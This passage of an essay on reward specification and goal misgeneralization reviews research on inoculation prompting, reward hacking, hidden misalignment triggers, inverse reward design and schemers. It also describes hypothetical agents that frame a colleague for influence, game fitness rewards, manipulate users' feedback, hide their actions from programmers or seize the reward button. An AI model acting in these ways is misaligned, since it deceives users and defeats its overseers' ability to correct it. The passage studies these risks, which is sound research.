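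Critics questioned whether the examples were honest, because a language model had filtered them. Azarbal replied that she had checked many by hand and removed two or three hacks the filter had missed. The team had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no filter. Another critic objected to the claim that these honest examples produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. The ordinary training had kept the prompt that asked for hacks, so by the logic of inoculation it should have taught less hacking than usual.

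Turner saw the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. One reader pointed out that the experiment shows something narrower, because the model trained directly on its written reasoning and so unsurprisingly learned to reason that way. Turner's view is about computations inside the network, which may not match what the model writes. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help separate the two, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a useful test.

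### Was the rewarded behavior really the same?

In supervised training, researchers choose the text the model learns from, so they can keep it identical across training runs. Wichers and colleagues changed only the prompt, and the resulting models behaved differently. These experiments provide the best evidence that training on identical behavior can produce different dispositions. They involve no reward, but a policy-gradient update has a similar form to a supervised update, with the return as a multiplier.

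In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples, and the prompt affects what it writes. A model with permission to hack may start sooner and reason about hacking differently, so two runs with the same reward function and the same final rate of hacking can have rewarded different text during training. Jose and Stastny say a drawback of inoculation prompting is that it can speed up hacking. Their comparison shows that the reward function does not determine a model's dispositions, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if every rewarded answer were also the same.

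Azarbal's experiment falls between these cases. Its two main runs used the same text, including the reasoning, so the difference between them came from the prompt. But "perfect labels" refers only to the final answers, and a reward based on those answers would also have reinforced the preceding reasoning, whatever it contained.

### From dispositions to goals

*Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), gives a reason to doubt the natural explanation of inoculation prompting, which is that the model learns to hack only with permission. They used supervised training on examples of bad behavior, such as insecure code and obvious lies, with prompts that made the behavior acceptable. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when the test prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the test prompt was harmless or had the opposite meaning.

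The models misbehaved even after reading an instruction with the opposite meaning, which a model that had learned to wait for permission should not do. They seem to have learned, at least in part, to behave badly after a certain kind of sentence. Training closer to reinforcement learning, using examples the model had written itself or written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

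Other attempts to prevent emergent misalignment can leave the same kind of hidden trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when it was told to format its answers as Python code. A low rate of misaligned answers on a standard test may therefore mean only that the test did not resemble the training data.

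Even a disposition that appeared in every context would not show which goal the model has. In the framing scenario, the firm will expand its AI trading program if one more human manager is caught in a compliance violation. A model that frames a colleague may therefore be pursuing influence or higher trading returns, or it may be acting out the kind of villain associated with cheating in its pretraining text. An experimenter could distinguish some of these possibilities by changing the scenario so that the model gained nothing from framing the colleague. A model that wanted influence should then leave him alone, while one that was playing a villain might frame him anyway.

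## Whether the whole training set-up is the real specification

Changing the starting weights, the share of levels with the coin away from the wall, or a sentence in the prompt can change what an agent does in new situations, even when its reward function stays the same. One response is that the designers specify an agent's goal through everything they put into training, not just the reward, whether they mean to or not.

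Let x stand for the set-up (the reward, any shaping, the prior, the curriculum and the context), and let z stand for the chance events in a training run, such as the order of the examples. Training produces a policy π = T(x, z), which has some goal g(π). The thesis makes the causal claim that x as a whole determines how probable each goal is, and that the reward alone does not. It also makes the specification claim that x is therefore what the designers have specified.

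It is hard to deny that the whole training set-up determines which goals an agent acquires, because a training run is a computation and its result depends on its inputs. A complete list of those inputs includes the learning algorithm, since Shao and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards on Qwen to clipping, a detail of that algorithm. Most of the disagreement is about what "specified" means.

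### Reading a reward together with its environment

A company that finds its pebble collector ignoring white pebbles could put white pebbles on the training beaches, or start from a network that detects shape more strongly than color, without changing the reward function. It is hard to see why editing the reward would change the specification but editing the beaches would not. The boundary between the reward and the rest of the training set-up is also partly a matter of convention, since Wiewiora showed that a designer can put the same information into shaping rewards or into starting estimates.

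*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more formal reason for considering the reward and the environment together. It treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes the reward with only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later encounters lava.

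Their method assumes that a designer is likelier to write a reward if it leads to behavior that she would truly value in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behavior that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that each candidate reward is the true one.

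A small example shows how much the environment matters. A short path to the target is worth 8 and a long one 5, and lava is worth either 0 or −10. Alice can give lava a weight of 0 or −10, and she chooses 0. β is 1.

- **No lava in training.** Both weights send the robot along the same path, so Alice was equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava. Her 0 is no evidence about lava at all.
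- **Lava on the short path in training.** A weight of 0 sends the robot across the lava, and −10 sends it the long way round. If lava is harmless, crossing is worth 8 and the detour 5, so Alice writes 0 with probability e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁵), about 95%. If lava costs 10, crossing is worth −2, and the probability falls to e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁵), about 0.09%. Her 0 now favors harmless lava by about 1,000 to 1.

The robot still has to act when it has no information about lava. If it assigns a 10% probability to a lava penalty of 10, crossing is worth 7 on average, so a robot that maximizes average reward would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made their robot sample plausible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. In a grid world with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test maps, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

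In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training, just as roundness and greyness occurred together on the pebble beaches. In the test, one sensor's readings for lava matched the target, while the other's matched grass. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

A drawback of this caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also works well only if something close to the true reward is among the candidates. Later work gathers more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that the designer writes separately for several environments. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) ask the designer to compare reward functions, and choose the comparisons that should reveal most about the true one. They point out that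 adjusting a reward by trial and error guarantees good behavior only in the training environment.

Inverse reward design supports the thesis up to a point. It shows that a reward function means little without the environments its author had in mind. But the robot makes this inference because its programmers built it to, and nothing comparable made the CoinRun agent consider why the coin was always by the wall. The robot is also trying to infer Alice's intention, which lies outside the set-up. The lava-free map and the written reward fit both views of lava, so they don't specify what she wants, and the robot remains unsure.

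### Selection and motives

The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, predicts the agent's own motives from both the pressures of training and priors. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that influences the agent's actions. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two, the question is which patterns act during training in ways that most help them to have influence in deployment.

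The post names three prominent answers:

- **Fitness-seekers** want that influence for its own sake, or want something close to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** want influence as a means to some other long-term goal, which could be almost anything.
- **Kludges** pursue a collection of proxies that happened to work in training, such as hard-coding test cases and flattering the user.

A pebble collector might want a high counter, might want peace and quiet after deployment and collect pebbles to get it, or might have picked up separate attractions to grey things, round things and the depot. At their best, these three patterns produce the same behaviour in training. In the simplest model of training, a pattern's final weight is its initial weight multiplied by a factor for how well it scored. If the three patterns start in the ratio 1:1:8 and score equally well, they finish at 1:1:8. The reward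 has eliminated many other patterns, but the ratio among these three comes entirely from their initial weights.

This makes the causal claim useful to researchers by directing them to particular features of training. The follow-up also admits that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI system's motives. Its author expects motives to keep changing in deployment, especially once AI systems have better memory and communicate with each other, much as culture changed what people want. If so, the training set-up does not determine which goals an agent has a year later. If deployment is counted as part of the set-up, x includes countless conversations and events that no designer chose.

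### Causing a goal and specifying it

An architect's plans and a building crew together determine how a wall turns out. If the crew mixes bad concrete and the wall cracks, the plans still didn't call for a crack. People write specifications partly so they can check the product against them, and the product must be able to fail that check.

If the whole training set-up is the specification, no agent can fail to meet it. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would have met its specification exactly, because its reward, levels and network together produced an agent that runs to the wall. Nothing would count as goal misgeneralization any more, even though agents would behave just as they did before.

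A supporter of the thesis could reply that software works this way too. A program carries out its code, bugs included, and the code still specifies what the program does. But a programmer can often read a few lines of code and predict what they will do with an untried input. It is much harder to predict an agent's behavior in new situations from its training set-up. Someone who knows that every coin lay beside the wall can guess that the agent might head for the wall, but would have had more trouble guessing that Langosco and colleagues' maze agent would put color before shape, which the researchers learned only by testing it.

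The same set-up can also produce different results by chance, as it did in Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping. If a set-up produces one goal two-thirds of the time and another goal the rest of the time, a full description of it does not settle which goal the company's agent has. The company could make the run repeatable by recording the random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance events. The set-up and seed together would then determine the goal almost exactly. But nobody picks a seed because of the goal it leads to, so including it would make the set-up an even stranger specification, although a more complete cause of the goal.

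Defenders of reward can offer a simpler picture, in which the reward is the specification and the rest of the training set-up is implementation, which can go wrong. This fits Sutton's description of reward in his lecture slides as "goals in terms of experience". It also allows an agent to fall short of its specification, which the thesis that the whole set-up is the specification does not.

But people often judge an agent by something other than its reward. OpenAI wanted its boat to race, so it counted the boat's circling as a failure despite the high score. Singh and colleagues wanted their animal to eat, but their best reward favored opening boxes.

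The causal claim therefore holds up much better than the specification claim. Designers choose, or at least accept, the whole set-up, and they are responsible for what it produces. But their specification is the standard they would use to show that the agent had gone wrong. The reward may capture part of that standard, and a full description of the training run usually adds little more.

### A reward that users can adjust

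Silver and Sutton, who helped write "Reward is enough", have since proposed a way to make agents pursue what their users want. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they expect future agents to learn mainly from long streams of their own experience rather than from human text. They argue that human judges limit an agent when they score its plans before anyone has tried them, because they will reject good ideas that they do not appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens afterward. For example, a person who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

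Silver and Sutton grant that an agent pursuing a single signal, however intelligent it becomes, does not look like an assistant that users can steer. Their suggestion is to let a neural network compute the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for better fitness, the network might return something like this:

R = w₁ × (heart-rate score) + w₂ × (hours of sleep) + w₃ × (steps taken)

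The agent learns to increase the reward R, while the user's reports of satisfaction adjust how the network combines the signals. If a user complains that he is sleeping 14 hours a day, w₂, the weight on sleep, should fall. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, with user feedback at the top level and grounded signals below. The optimal reward problem has the same two levels.

They expect this to make mistakes correctable. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the targets they set for each other when someone games them, and concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also acknowledge that people will have fewer chances to step in when agents work alone for long periods.

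The proposal turns the reward from a fixed formula into one that people can keep revising. It does not address which goal an agent acquires when several fit the revised reward. An agent trained on R could come to pursue the user's fitness, the number of steps on the tracker, or favorable reports from the user.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the alignment of this kind of agent, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from reinforcement learning agents, but he thinks the plan would fail dangerously. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a capable agent could raise R by attaching the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. If the user's feedback counts, the agent could force or manipulate the user into giving better feedback. Letting feedback choose among many possible rewards does not help if every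 one of them has such a flaw.

Byrnes also doubts that designers can rely on correcting the reward as they go. At present they train an agent, watch it, and if it misbehaves, switch it off and change something. He expects this to keep working for a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat its programmers' interventions as another obstacle to get around, for example by hiding what it is doing.

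Even a flawless reward would not satisfy Byrnes, because such agents judge a new plan by a learned estimate of its value, and the estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any in training. His example is a person whose learned values lead them to avoid an addictive drug, even though the drug would be rewarding. Some alcoholics take a medicine to help them avoid drinking, which Byrnes likens to editing their own reward function. The reward could correct an agent's estimate after the agent had acted, but that would be too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function.

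Byrnes's examples are convincing against any fixed list of signals, and Cohen's argument about the camera gives a general reason to expect more such examples. Byrnes's claim that every reward in the space is dangerous has weaker support. He supports it with the examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he cannot game, not with a proof or an experiment. He thinks some combination of reward and training environment would probably produce a capable and compassionate agent, but that nobody has found it yet.

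One commenter suggested that the problem might limit itself. An agent that games its reward will write code and papers that only look good, so companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build anything very capable. Byrnes answered that a person with a reward button could simply wait until the results were clear, such as until the money was in the bank. That would work until the agent could seize the button. He added that this approach would not produce trustworthy alignment research, because people can be persuaded by bad arguments about alignment and might never find out.

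In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research, and he has not claimed to have solved any of this. Both he and Sutton have founded companies to build agents that learn from experience. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* describes the aim of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, as an "endlessly learning superintelligence". *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5 billion by September 2026.

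Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab together, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating what it has learned. If they are right, the world supplies much of an agent's curriculum, and the designers cannot list that curriculum in advance. If the specification is the whole training set-up, then nobody knows the specification until the agent has finished learning, and these agents may never finish.

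### What each approach puts in writing

Companies that train language models also describe, in ordinary prose, the character they want the models to have. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. People can read these documents, object to them, and compare them with what a model does, so they are specifications in the usual sense.

Sutton explained in an interview with Communications of the ACM that feedback in reinforcement learning is evaluative: the agent gets a reward or a penalty rather than instructions about what it should have done. A written statement, by contrast, gives instructions and can cover situations that never come up in training.

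The document affects a model's weights only through training, however. Developers have to turn it into examples, scores or text for the model to learn from, and the result depends on what the model already associates with the words. This is one reason Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects alignment to become harder if reinforcement learning agents replace language models. He points out that these agents' reward functions are written in code rather than natural language, so to instruct an agent to be honest, developers would first need a definition of honesty that a program could compute.

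A model's agreement with a document does not show that it will behave accordingly. Jose and Stastny's synthetic documents changed what their model said about reward hacking, but did not prevent the misalignment that followed. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises a similar worry that a model might learn to pass tests while its underlying motives stay the same.

| Approach | What the designers make explicit | What they leave implicit |
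|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | How to score behavior | The prior, and why the training situations are the way they are |
| Inverse reward design | The reward, the environment it was meant for, and the candidate true rewards | Anything the designer wants that no candidate captures |
| User-adjusted reward | The available signals, and how feedback changes their use | The prior, and what the agent may do before feedback arrives |
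| Written statement of character | The intended behavior, including in some situations absent from training | How training turns the text into behavior |

These approaches can work together. The pebble company could write "collect round pebbles, whatever their color" even if every round pebble on its training beaches is grey. Writing this does not make the agent obey, but if the agent passes over a white round pebble for a grey square one, the company knows the fault is in the agent rather than the test. It can then look for the cause in the beaches, the starting weights or the prompt.
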